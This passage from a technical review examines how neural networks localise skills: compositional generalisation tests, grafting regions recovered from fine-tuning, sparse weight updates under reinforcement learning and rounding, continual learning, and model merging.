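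Better training data could bring the whole model closer to a compositional solution. Kumon and Yanaka added training sentences in which relative clauses, such as "who was in the room", modified both kinds of object. The full model's accuracy on the original test improved by about 40%, but only slightly when they erased the relevant grammatical information, so most of the gain must have depended on that information.

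One weakness of the study is that "non-compositional" covers any method that works without the erased features, and Kumon and Yanaka did not identify the one used. LEACE can also miss information that a linear classifier can't read, but they argue that little of it remained because erasing everything was usually enough to ruin performance. LEACE did little damage to unrelated information. After they erased phrase boundaries, a classifier could still translate all the individual words in 89% of sentences, compared with 90% before.

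The search may also have created part of the ability, since the masks kept about 50% to 71% of the weights in each layer, roughly the range that worked best in random networks. Even if the search only found an ability that was already there, high accuracy on new combinations is not enough to show that a subnetwork is compositional.

### New sequences with familiar results

Some combinations that look new are also equivalent to ones the model has already learned. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions to six-letter strings, then tested them on sequences that were not in the training data. Sorting the letters and then picking the most common one, for example, gives the same result as picking the most common letter and then sorting that single letter. A model that learned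 the first sequence can answer the second without combining anything.

Pruthi and colleagues grouped sequences of functions that gave the same output for at least 1% of inputs. Models trained only on final answers got 70% right when every test sequence belonged to a group seen in training, but 4% when none did. In another experiment, each function was a random lookup table, so different sequences almost never had the same effect. Models trained only on final answers scored 0% on new sequences of every length from two to six functions. Models trained to write out each intermediate result were nearly perfect on the same test, but did worse when functions appeared in positions they had rarely occupied in training.

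The experiments did not examine the models' internals, but they are relevant to whether internal structure explains generalisation. If a test contains many familiar results under new names, a model without reusable parts can pass it, and the relationship between structure and success will look weaker than it is. *Disassociating performance from compositional feature learning* (2025) likewise argues that networks can succeed on particular tests outside their training data without a compositional strategy.

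### Predicting generalisation from internal structure

One way to test the relationship is to train many networks that behave identically on familiar data and see whether their internals predict their behaviour on unfamiliar data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* with 270 small transformers that classified strings of brackets. Every training string either was properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. The test strings, such as ")(", had equal numbers in the wrong order, so each network's answers showed which rule it had learned.

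All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On new strings, some followed the nesting rule and others followed the counting rule. A few single-layer networks relied only on the first symbol, a shortcut they did not use on familiar strings.

Li and colleagues then used only familiar strings to look for attention heads that tracked violations of nesting, meaning points in a string where more brackets had been closed than opened so far. Among both two-layer and three-layer networks, those with such a head were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new strings.

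The presence of these heads predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule, but the heads did not always cause it to. Some of them consistently attended to violations, and when Li and colleagues replaced the attention patterns in networks with this kind of head with uniform attention, the networks got worse at the rule. A more common kind of head switched between violations and non-violations depending on how the string ended. Networks with this kind got better after the same intervention, so the head had been interfering with the rule.

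The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms compensate on familiar data but fail on new data. This is a problem for mask searches too, because ablation on familiar examples may reveal little about which parts a network needs for unfamiliar ones.

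They repeated the analysis with 79 networks that turned English statements into questions. A head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary, such as "does" in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", strongly predicted that a network would use the right grammatical rule on new sentences, but ablating these heads had essentially no effect on the networks' behaviour.

Similarly, Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the intermediate answer to a two-step question was much more visible in a language model's activations when the model's final answer was right than when it was wrong. But they found little evidence that the visible step caused the right answers.

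### Components outside the single-skill circuits

When we take the union of the circuits for each step of a compound ability, we assume that the ability needs no other parts. Sheng and Fu examined this assumption in transformers with about 416 million weights that learned to write proofs. Some tasks needed one rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q. Others needed two, such as proving "(p and q) or r" when nothing is known about r. For each compound task, they measured the bridge fraction, the share of the task's circuit that belongs to none of the circuits for the individual rules.

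They compared models that had been trained differently before reinforcement learning (training by reward). Those that had followed a full curriculum improved the most on compound proofs, by 25 and 31 percentage points in two versions of the experiment. Their bridge fractions were 34% and 16%, while no other group's exceeded 5.4%. In one model, removing all the bridge components reduced accuracy on the five compound tasks from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, but accuracy on the individual rules stayed above 99%.

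This suggests that compound proofs require extra circuitry, perhaps to pass results between the rules, which a union of the single-rule circuits would leave out. The evidence that the amount of this circuitry is related to performance is much weaker, because it comes from two groups of models, of which the group that improved more had the smaller bridge fraction. The reinforcement learning also used compound proofs, so the experiment shows how models learn to combine rules but not how they generalise to unseen combinations.

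### When the parts match the problem

The evidence that structure helps is clearer when the network's parts correspond to the parts of the problem. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* trained networks on a bell-shaped function that squares each of two inputs, adds the squares and applies an exponential. The modular network had a separate block for each input, and each block learned a quadratic function, matching the squaring step in the formula. This explains why the modular network could continue the curve far outside its training range when the others could not, although its designers had supplied the right division in advance.

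Internal representations can also match a problem's structure without separate modules. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that a vision model may fail on new combinations of features even when one can read each feature from its activations. Models succeeded when their activations were the sum of a part for each feature, such as one for "red" and one for "circle". One can then predict the activations for a blue circle by subtracting those for a red square from those for a red circle and adding those for a blue square. The study proves that, under this condition, two combinations for each value of a feature are enough for perfect generalisation. The condition can break down when the features have too many values for the available dimensions.

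In *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026) tested built-in modules on a task where the right division was less obvious. Their network, SyncNet, had to determine whether two of 36 objects in a picture stood in a given spatial relation. During training, each object appeared with only some of the others, and the test used the pairs left out of training. SyncNet divides the picture among modules with their own weights, and a changing signal called a phase controls how strongly any two modules communicate.

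SyncNet was the most accurate of the networks compared in the three settings with the fewest training pairs, leading by 5.1 percentage points in the hardest. A version without phases, which used the modules' content to choose which ones should communicate, did equally well when trained from scratch. Willems and colleagues therefore credit the division into modules, not the phases. In earlier work on the same task, however, modular networks generalised well only when researchers specified by hand both what each module was for and how to connect the modules. Attempts to learn either from the data failed.

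## Grafting: locating what fine-tuning changed

Panigrahi and colleagues used grafting to find out which of the changes made by fine-tuning a new skill depends on. Their grafted model takes the fine-tuned value of a weight where a mask m is 1, and the pretrained value everywhere else:

θ_graft = m ⊙ θ_ft + (1 − m) ⊙ θ_pre = θ_pre + m ⊙ (θ_ft − θ_pre)

Suppose fine-tuning moved one weight from 0.30 to 0.34 and another from −0.12 to −0.13. If the mask selects only the first, the grafted model uses 0.34 and −0.12. A pruned model with the same mask would use 0.34 and 0.

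The mask locates part of what fine-tuning changed rather than a whole ability, because the graft still relies on what the model learned in pretraining. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the weights outside the mask to zero instead of their pretrained values, even masks that kept 90% of the weights captured no skill without retraining.

### Searching the changes

The search looks for a mask with at most s ones that minimises the grafted model's loss on the task. It starts from a mask m₀ containing the 0.001% of weights that moved furthest during fine-tuning, about 850 weights in the main experiments. Each weight then gets an adjustable number S, and the mask is

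m = m₀ ⊙ (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − m₀) ⊙ σ(S)

Here σ(S) measures how far the search has reversed the initial choice for each weight. It begins near 0, so m begins near m₀. If σ(S) rises to 0.9, the mask entry for a weight that started inside the mask drops to 0.1, and the entry for one that started outside rises to 0.9. Panigrahi and colleagues run only 100 steps of gradient descent, so most entries change little and the region stays small without a penalty on its size.

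This search works better than taking the weights that moved most because it also accounts for how sensitive the loss is to each weight. The gradient for a mask entry is the loss gradient for the corresponding weight, multiplied by the weight's change during fine-tuning. A large change therefore has little effect on the mask entry if the loss is insensitive to that weight, while a smaller change in a sensitive weight can be enough for the search to select it. Both factors are tiny, which is presumably why the search uses a learning rate of 10 million, compared with 0.01 or less for fine-tuning.

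### How much of the skill a graft recovers

The main experiments used RoBERTa-base, an improved version of BERT, on 13 tasks such as judging sentiment, sorting news by topic and recognising paraphrases. Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each task with up to 4,096 examples per class, and limited each grafting region to 0.01% of the weights, which is fewer than 8,500.

They also tried random regions, and regions chosen by Fisher information, an estimate of how strongly the pretrained model's outputs depend on each weight. Grafting so few randomly chosen weights hardly changes the model, so the random column below is roughly the pretrained model's score. The last column is the share of fine-tuning's improvement over that score that the learned graft recovers.

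| Task | Random region | Fisher region | Learned region | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 77.8 | 90.8 | 92.4 | 92.3 | all |
| AG News (topic) | 65.8 | 80.3 | 91.1 | 92.7 | 94% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 50.7 | 65.1 | 84.7 | 88.0 | 91% |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 51.6 | 57.0 | 76.3 | 79.6 | 88% |

The scores are accuracies, except for QQP, which uses F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms.

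Panigrahi and colleagues report that grafts recover over 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance. They measure this as a share of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, which is generous. On QNLI, the graft's accuracy of 84.7% is 96% of the fine-tuned model's 88.0%, but guessing already gives 50%, so the graft keeps only about 91% of the gain over guessing. By the same measure, a graft that added nothing to the pretrained model would score 57% on QNLI and 84% on SST-2, where the pretrained model does well before fine-tuning.

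The 95% figure also has exceptions by its own measure, the share of accuracy kept. With 64 training examples per class, accuracy on TREC, which sorts questions by type, fell from 93.1% to 86.8%, so the graft kept 93%. Two other tasks also fell slightly short of 95%. GPT-2 small needed regions of 0.05% of the weights, and on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, its graft kept 93.5% of the accuracy and 88% of the gain over guessing. These corrections do not undermine the main result, which I would still call remarkable if a ten-thousandth of the weights kept only four-fifths of the gain.

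On QNLI, the grafted and fine-tuned models give the same answer for 88.9% of test examples, well above the roughly 76% expected if their errors were independent. They still disagree on about one example in nine, so the grafted model is not simply a smaller copy of the fine-tuned one.

With up to 50,000 training examples per class, regions containing 0.03% of the weights were enough to keep over 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. The region therefore grew much more slowly than the training set. For most tasks, it lay mainly in the middle layers. Most of the selected weights were attention weights that determine what information a head passes on, weights in the first half of each feedforward block, or weights that rescale activations between blocks.

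Biases made poor grafting regions, even though BitFit, a method that trains only the biases, reaches 87.8% on QNLI. The biases can learn the task when nothing else is trained, but ordinary fine-tuning does not put the skill there. Grafting is used to find where fine-tuning put a skill, which can differ from where the skill could be learned.

### Calibration and transfer

Grafts also improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. To measure calibration error, Panigrahi and colleagues group predictions by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. A model that is always 98% confident but right 88% of the time has an error of 10 percentage points.

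They then tested whether models trained on QNLI could do SNLI, which involves classifying one statement as following from another or contradicting it. Guessing gives about 50% on both tasks.

| Model trained on QNLI | Accuracy on QNLI | Calibration error on QNLI | Accuracy on SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 88.0 | 10.2 | 62.1 |
| Graft, 0.01% of weights | 84.7 | 1.0 | 80.1 |
| Graft, 1% of weights | 86.5 | 3.1 | 74.8 |
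| Same 0.01% region, retrained | 87.4 | 2.0 | 66.4 |
| BitFit | 87.8 | 8.1 | 57.4 |

Panigrahi and colleagues conclude that the graft captures the "core" of the skill. The fine-tuned model answers all its QNLI training examples correctly but only 88% of new ones. With sparse grafts, the gap between training and new examples is about one percentage point. Much of what the graft discards therefore seems fitted to the particular training examples, and it makes the model overconfident.

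However, the transfer result does not depend entirely on having found the right weights. WiSE-FT, which moves every weight part of the way back to its pretrained value without any localisation, scored 79.6% on SNLI at its best setting, against 80.0% for the graft in the same comparison. It gave up more accuracy on QNLI (80.5% against 84.2%) but had the better trade-off on a sentiment task. Staying close to the pretrained model may therefore explain much of the improvement. Grafting offered little or no advantage for small shifts, such as from one collection of film reviews to another.

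Panigrahi and colleagues also reset the weights in the graft to their pretrained values and trained only those weights. This retrained region did better than the graft on QNLI and much worse on SNLI. The transferable part of the skill must therefore depend on the values the weights acquired during full fine-tuning, so knowing which weights to train is not enough to reproduce it.

These experiments test whether the region's fine-tuned values are sufficient to give the pretrained model the skill. A test of whether they are necessary would reset the region to its pretrained values and keep every other change from fine-tuning. If the model still performed the task, the other changes would also be sufficient for the skill.

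### The optimiser matters

Panigrahi and colleagues obtained these results with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Most developers of language models use AdamW, which divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its past gradients. If one weight has a steady gradient of 0.1 and another of 0.0001, SGD moves the first a thousand times as far, while AdamW moves both by about the same amount.

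When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned models on a single task with AdamW, they found no sparse region that performed well. Such regions reappeared when they added an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the total distance the weights move from their pretrained values. The penalty pulls every weight back with the same force, so a weight moves far only if doing so reduces the loss enough to outweigh the penalty. Sparse regions also appeared without the penalty when they trained one model on eight tasks at once with AdamW.

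The failure with AdamW suggests that the search cannot assemble a classifier from almost any set of changes, even though it can choose any 8,500 of 85 million weights. This is only indirect evidence, because the changes differ in size as well as arrangement. A search over random changes of matching size would be a better control.

SGD and AdamW reached similar accuracy when fine-tuning the same pretrained RoBERTa model on the same tasks, including sentiment classification, but only one of them left a compact region. The pretrained model therefore makes a compact solution possible, but the training method determines whether the fine-tuned model contains one.

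*Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models* trains for compactness directly. It uses the grafting formula on models with up to 8 billion weights, but adjusts the mask and the weight changes together to keep as few changes as possible while the task loss stays below a fixed limit. This gave 2.4 to 2.9 times the sparsity of adjusting the mask alone. Weights outside the selected region keep their original values, so the training confines the behaviour to a known location. The result does not show where ordinary fine-tuning would have put it.

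### Small changes from reinforcement learning

Developers now train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after this stage. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, left 6% to 15% unchanged. Because most weights stayed the same during reinforcement learning, no search was needed to isolate the small subnetwork that had changed.

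Nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of the changed weights, and the changes within a matrix did not reduce to a few simple patterns. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the small number of changed weights mainly to training on answers the model was already likely to give. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar answers left 7% to 8% unchanged.

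They also repeated the training with every weight outside the changed set frozen. These models performed at least as well on average, and 94.0% of their weights matched the fully trained model in one experiment and 90.5% in another. The frozen weights match almost automatically, which inflates these figures. If the runs were as sparse as the corresponding public models, only about two-thirds of the weights that could move ended up at matching values in the first experiment, and about three-fifths in the second.

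The measured size of the "small subnetwork" depends on which weights count as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001. With a tolerance a thousand times smaller, the share of unchanged weights in their sparsest model fell from 96.0% to 71.8%. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead counts a weight as changed whenever its stored value differs. It reports that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, still more than the 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

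### Changes lost to rounding

Part of the explanation is that most of these models use bfloat16, a number format that stores only two or three significant decimal digits, so a small enough change rounds back to the old value. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, put the threshold at roughly 1/256 of the weight's size, or 0.000078 for a weight of 0.02. At a typical learning rate, one AdamW step is about 0.000003, so changing the stored value would take about 26 steps in the same direction.

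In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value from one step to the next. Training usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which small steps accumulate, so more weights differ by the end. The sparsity of the changes largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate. They also cite *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which found that the sparsity mostly vanishes with 32-bit storage, although the models perform no better.

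The sparse result holds even if rounding erases some weight changes. An erased change has no effect on the network that runs, so the remaining changes must produce the whole skill. But because of rounding, the number of changed weights depends partly on the learning rate and the number format, which makes it a poor measure of how compact the skill is.

Zhu and colleagues argue that precision is not the full explanation, because the changes fall in similar places across runs. They compared five models trained from the same starting point with different data and methods. In one layer, the sets of changed weights had an average IoU of 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, where chance would give 0.37 to 0.47. They then rewrote some layers so that the network computed the same function with differently arranged weights. The overlap in changed weights with an ordinary run fell to chance in those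 layers and stayed high in the others.

They take this as evidence that the structure of the pretrained weights steers the changes. However, rounding could explain some of it. A smaller update is enough to change a small weight after rounding, all five runs began with the same small weights, and rearranging a layer changes which positions hold them. Either way, the positions that change depend on both how the pretrained model happens to encode a function and what training teaches it.

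In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared four optimisers for training Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The scores are averages over six mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Optimiser | Adapts the step size for each weight? | Weights unchanged | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | yes | 91.30% | 69.5 |
| RMSProp | yes | 86.47% | 71.1 |
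| SGD | no | 99.99% | 70.0 |
| SGD with momentum | no | 99.99% | 67.3 |

AdamW changed hundreds of times as many weights as SGD for about the same score. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that adaptive step sizes enlarge small updates that would otherwise be lost to rounding. Panigrahi and colleagues found the same difference between optimisers in a much smaller model, though they measured it differently. A graft selects 0.01% of the weights from a larger set of changes, whereas here about 0.01% is every weight that SGD changed by more than the tolerance, which is still around 800,000 weights in an 8-billion-weight model.

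Sparse changes do not guarantee that a model keeps its other skills, because the number of weights changed does not determine how much its behaviour changes. Shenfeld and colleagues compared many fine-tuned models and found that neither the sparsity nor the size of the weight changes consistently predicted how much a model forgot. KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities had shifted on the new task, was a better predictor and accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in their language models.

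### Which layers change in larger models

Studies of larger models differ on which layers fine-tuning affects most. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined models with 1 to 32 billion weights and found the largest weight changes in the top layers. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that most updates from reinforcement learning fall in the intermediate layers, but Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) found them spread fairly evenly across layers. The first study measured the size of the changes made by supervised fine-tuning, while the other two counted the weights changed by reinforcement learning. Neither measure establishes which changes are necessary for the skill.

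In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this by grafting whole layers. They used six sets of models, each with a base model, a version trained to reason and a version trained to follow instructions. The models had 3 to 14 billion weights. In each set, they compared activations in the base and reasoning models to select a span of neighbouring layers whose relation to the rest of the network had shifted most. The spans covered 15% to 35% of the layers. They then copied all the weights in the span from the reasoning model into the instruction-following one, without further training.

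Accuracy rose by an average of 3.2 to 5.1 percentage points on three sets of mathematics problems, while grafts of the same width that avoided the span lowered it. On one set of problems, two of the six models got worse. The grafted models still solved 91.9% of the problems that the instruction-following models could already solve, compared with 82.2% for grafts elsewhere. A span of layers is a much coarser location than a few thousand weights, and the graft replaces whatever instruction training had put in those layers.

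The shift in activations was almost uncorrelated with the size of the weight changes (median correlation −0.014). Grafts centred on the layers whose weights had changed most did worse in all 18 comparisons, so in these models too, the size of a weight change was a poor indicator of its usefulness.

Lee and colleagues also tracked such a span in OLMo 3 7B during supervised training on reasoning. The span's pattern of activation shifts was almost complete after 12,000 steps, but accuracy on two sets of competition problems then rose by another 13 to 18 points. Those gains must have come from changes outside the span, or from changes within it that the measure did not detect.

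## Several skills in one fine-tuned model

Panigrahi and colleagues tested whether one model keeps different skills in different weights, which grafting from single-task models can't show. They fine-tuned one RoBERTa-base model on eight datasets at once, using SGD. The datasets cover sentiment, paraphrases, entailment between sentences and other kinds of classification. The model was about as accurate as models fine-tuned on a single task each.

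They then searched this model for a grafting region for each task, using only that task's loss. The regions overlapped very little, but similar tasks, such as SST-2 and CR (both reviews) or SNLI and MNLI (both entailment), shared somewhat more weights.

Two random regions of 8,500 weights, the upper limit in the single-task experiments, would share less than one weight on average, so the overlap between similar tasks could be small and still be far above chance. These searches started from an empty mask. When they started instead from the weights that had changed most, the regions overlapped more because they all began with the same weights.

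### Which tasks a region helps

Panigrahi and colleagues also grafted each region onto the pretrained model and tested it on all eight tasks. For each task, they computed

relative gain = (P_graft − P_pre) / (P_multi − P_pre)

where P is accuracy on that task for the grafted, pretrained and multi-task models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pretrained model scores 60%, the multi-task model 90% and the grafted model 81%. The relative gain is 21/30 = 0.70. A graft with no effect scores 0, and a harmful one scores below 0. The score is unreliable when fine-tuning adds little. If the multi-task model had reached only 65%, one percentage point would change the relative gain by 0.20.

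Most regions helped with their own task and a few related ones. The region for QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question) also helped with QQP (deciding whether two questions mean the same thing), presumably because both involve questions. The region for MRPC, a paraphrase task with ordinary sentences, helped with QQP too, but the QQP region did not help with MRPC. Overlap alone can't explain this asymmetry, because the number of shared weights is the same in both directions. The QQP region may contain changes that only suit questions, though nobody has tested this.

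The regions were also specific to their tasks when the researchers trained the eight-task model with AdamW. In single-task models, AdamW without an L1 penalty had left no good sparse regions, but adding the penalty to the eight-task model made no clear difference. Panigrahi and colleagues speculate that having to do well on many tasks encourages a model to localise its skills. This is plausible, but the search method could also explain the result, because the single-task searches started from the weights that had moved furthest and the multi-task searches started from an empty mask. Running both searches on both kinds of model would separate these explanations.

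### Joining regions

The researchers next grafted the union of several regions, which they had found separately and had not optimised to work together. For five groups of tasks, the union kept around 70% of the gains on the group's tasks and related ones, but gave little benefit on other tasks. Ten gradient steps on the group's combined loss raised the share kept to about 80%.

The larger number of weights is unlikely to explain the success, because a union did not help with unrelated tasks. Grafting randomly chosen weights also has very little effect. In a model fine-tuned only on SST-2, grafting a random 0.01% of the weights, the size of a learned region, gave 77.8% accuracy, and grafting a random 1% gave 78.7%.

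However, the regions all came from one model, whose training had already made the eight skills compatible. The union also only makes the tasks available side by side, and each test example needs just one skill, such as judging sentiment or recognising a paraphrase. Composition in the stronger sense would require one skill to use another's result, for example to find the sentence that answers a question and then judge that sentence's sentiment. A model could do both tasks perfectly and still have no way to pass the result of the first to the second. A union of regions could also lack the kind of bridge components that Sheng and Fu found in their proof-writing models.

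### Learning tasks one after another

Panigrahi and colleagues also tested whether protecting a skill's region prevents forgetting, by training a model on three tasks in sequence. They first found each task's region from a separate fine-tuning run. When a task arrived, they trained only the weights in its region that were not in any earlier task's region. To test the model on a task, they kept the trained values in that task's region and all earlier tasks' regions, and reset every other weight to its pretrained value.

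| Training | QNLI (first) | AG News (second) | SST-2 (third) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 88.0 | 93.1 | 92.1 |
| Ordinary training in sequence | 67.5 | 87.6 | 92.0 |
| Grafting in sequence | 86.5 | 90.8 | 92.5 |

Ordinary training lost about 20 points on QNLI, while grafting lost 1.5. But grafting can't forget, because the QNLI test uses only weights that later training doesn't change. The result mainly shows that a region of about 5,000 weights is large enough to learn each task. Using BitFit to train a separate set of biases for each task, and storing each set, would also prevent forgetting, and it wouldn't require locating a region. The main drawback of grafting, which Panigrahi and colleagues acknowledge, is that each task needs its own grafted model, so someone has to know which task an input belongs to.

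*Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models*, from October 2026, avoids this by keeping one model for everything. The researchers sorted instructions into six categories from Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme used in education: memory, understanding, application, analysis, evaluation and creation. For each category, they measured how sensitive the loss was to each weight by averaging the absolute gradient over examples. They then selected the most sensitive weights in every matrix and trained a small Qwen3 model on 1.4 million instructions. A fixed classifier assigned each instruction to a category, and training on that instruction could change only the weights selected for its category.

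| Weights trained | Average score on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 26.86 |
| All | 24.23 |
| Most sensitive, by category | 38.92 |
| Least sensitive | 27.36 |
| Random | 25.95 |

For comparison, training randomly chosen weights caused little forgetting on several benchmarks, but the model also learned little. So changing few weights may be enough to protect old abilities, while learning new ones depends on which weights change.

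The model learned less than the averages indicate. Nearly half of the improvement over the base model came from CMMLU, a multiple-choice test on which the base model scored 0.02%, far below chance. The base model could probably answer many of the questions but did not give its answers in the expected format.

The study reports an average overlap of less than 0.002% between the six sets, but random sets would also overlap this little if each contained 0.004% of the weights. The gradients came from predicting an instruction's category, which is a different task from carrying out the instruction. The researchers caution that the separation does not prove strict functional independence. A better test would use each category's examples to train another category's weights. If the model learned just as well, the method would only have found weights that are generally easy to train.

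*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that restricting training to a small subset of parameters consistently reduces forgetting in language models, but that the most reliable remedy is to give the model access to earlier data during training. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) used models with built-in memory slots and updated only the slots most relevant to the new text. On factual questions, this gave a better balance between learning and forgetting than training all the weights or using LoRA, which trains small added matrices. Because these models were designed with a place for separate updates, the result provides little evidence about how ordinary fine-tuning arranges skills.

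### Merging separately trained models

Merging combines several models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights θ₀. It is a harder test of localisation than a union of regions from one model, because the models have never been trained together. Fine-tuning on task t changes the weights from θ₀ to θ_t, and the difference is the task vector, τ_t = θ_t − θ₀. The simplest merging method, task arithmetic, adds the task vectors, scales the sum by a number α and adds the result to θ₀. The merged model usually does worse on each task than the model fine-tuned for that task.

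If this happened because the tasks compete for the same weights, giving each task its own weights should prevent it. In *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression* (2024), Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues tested this with eight image-classification tasks. They divided the weights at random into eight equal sets and trained a different set for each task. The merged model kept 76.6% of the separate models' accuracy, compared with 77.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, so avoiding overlap did not help. A change made for one task can still alter the activations that another task's weights receive.

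The skills had not disappeared from the merged model, however. For models fine-tuned in the ordinary way, Wang and colleagues recovered them with a mask for each task:

m_t = 1 where |τ_t| ≥ λ_t × |τ_sum − τ_t|, and 0 elsewhere

Here τ_sum is the sum of all the task vectors, and λ_t controls how strict the mask is. Suppose the task changed a weight by 0.03 and the other tasks changed it by a total of −0.01. If λ_t is 1, the mask keeps the merged change of 0.02. If the other changes had added up to −0.05, the mask would return the weight to its pretrained value.

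With these masks, average accuracy on the eight tasks was 92.6%, compared with 92.8% for separate models and 70.8% for the unmasked merged model. With twenty tasks, the figures were 90.6%, 91.3% and 60.6%, in the same order. But each mask is calculated from the separate model and stores one bit for every weight, so some of the recovered skill may come from the mask. Masks that kept the largest 10% of changes for each task reached only 75.3% on the twenty tasks, so how the masks are chosen matters.

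Using a different mask for each task again requires knowing the task. To get a single model, Wang and colleagues kept only the changes that at least two masks had selected. In a larger image model with twenty tasks, this raised accuracy from 74.0% to 78.9%. The gain is odd if skills sit in separate regions, because the method deletes changes that matter to only one task. Apparently, these changes often harmed the other tasks more than they helped their own.

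In *Localize-and-Stitch*, He, Hu and colleagues (2024) kept a small region of weights for each task. They adapted the grafting search, added a penalty on the region's size and selected 1% of the weights per task. They then put all the regions into one model and averaged the fine-tuning changes where regions overlapped. Most pairs of regions had an intersection over union (IoU) below 5%, though random regions of this size would have 0.5%. The regions for four sentiment tasks overlapped more, and the tasks' changes to the shared weights pointed in almost the same direction.

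On twelve language tasks, the merged RoBERTa model scored 75.9%, compared with 67.5% for task arithmetic and 81.1% for separate models. A version that used no data and kept the largest 5% of changes scored 73.4%, compared with 62.6% for task arithmetic without data, so most of the improvement did not require a learned mask. But sparsity alone was not enough. TIES, which keeps the largest changes and resolves conflicts between their signs, did not improve when He and colleagues reduced the share it kept from 20% to 5%.

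### The right weights or fewer weights

He and colleagues also found that merging two conflicting tasks worked less well when their regions overlapped more. But larger regions overlap more and also change more weights, so this doesn't show whether the overlap or the number of changed weights matters. *CABS* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by keeping a random half of each task's weight changes and varying only the overlap. Lower overlap generally gave better merged models.

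They also compared ways of choosing a tenth of the changes for each of four language tasks:

| Changes kept in RoBERTa | Average accuracy after merging |
|---|---|
| All | 79.55 |
| Largest 10% | 78.53 |
| Random 10%, enlarged to compensate | 79.76 |
| Large changes, evenly spread, with no overlap | 81.70 |
| No merging: the best separate model for each task | 87.42 |

Randomly selected changes did better than the largest ones, whose positions overlapped more between tasks and clustered in parts of the network. Removing the overlap and spreading the selected changes evenly helped, but most of the gap between merged and separate models remained. The benefit was even smaller in Mistral-7B, where the average rose from 76.02 to 76.50. Yang, Qi and colleagues acknowledge that separate weights do not guarantee separate functions, because a network is not linear. These results are compatible with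 Wang and colleagues' experiment. Overlap can do some damage, but it is not the main reason merged models lose accuracy.

The best evidence that choosing the right parts matters comes from *CASS* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which masks attention heads and neurons instead of individual weights. A neuron's score is its average absolute activation on a task's examples, multiplied by the length of its outgoing weight vector. A head's score also depends on how specific the head is to the task. Before merging, the method resets low-scoring heads and neurons to their pretrained values.

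This raised task arithmetic's score from 66.36 to 70.12 on eight language tasks in RoBERTa, and from 61.37% to 65.29% on twenty image tasks. Random masks of the same size did not consistently help, and in RoBERTa they lowered the score, so the gain did not come simply from merging fewer changes. The gain was much smaller with stronger merging methods, and for one of them it was only 0.26 points in RoBERTa. These methods may already remove much of the interference that the masks target.

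In larger language models, keeping fewer changes can mean learning less. *MergeBench* (2025), which tested eight merging methods on models with up to 9 billion weights, found that sparsity helped to limit forgetting. But *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that plain task arithmetic improved steadily as it combined more models. With at least four models, it reliably beat the best individual model in three of four model families. TIES stayed close to the base model's performance, much like the random masks in continual learning, which preserved old abilities partly because they added little.

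Some combinations of tasks merge badly whatever the method. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged models for eight language tasks with five methods. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on SST-2 fell by less than 2% with four of the methods, but accuracy on QQP fell by 28% with all five. All five merged models scored exactly 63.2% on QQP, which suggests that they gave the same answer for every example.

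Cao and colleagues then looked for measures that predict such failures. Conflicts between weight changes, such as opposite signs, barely correlated with the failures, while differences between the models' internal activations correlated strongly. If the conflict is in the activations, a mask that only separates the weights will often fail to fix it.

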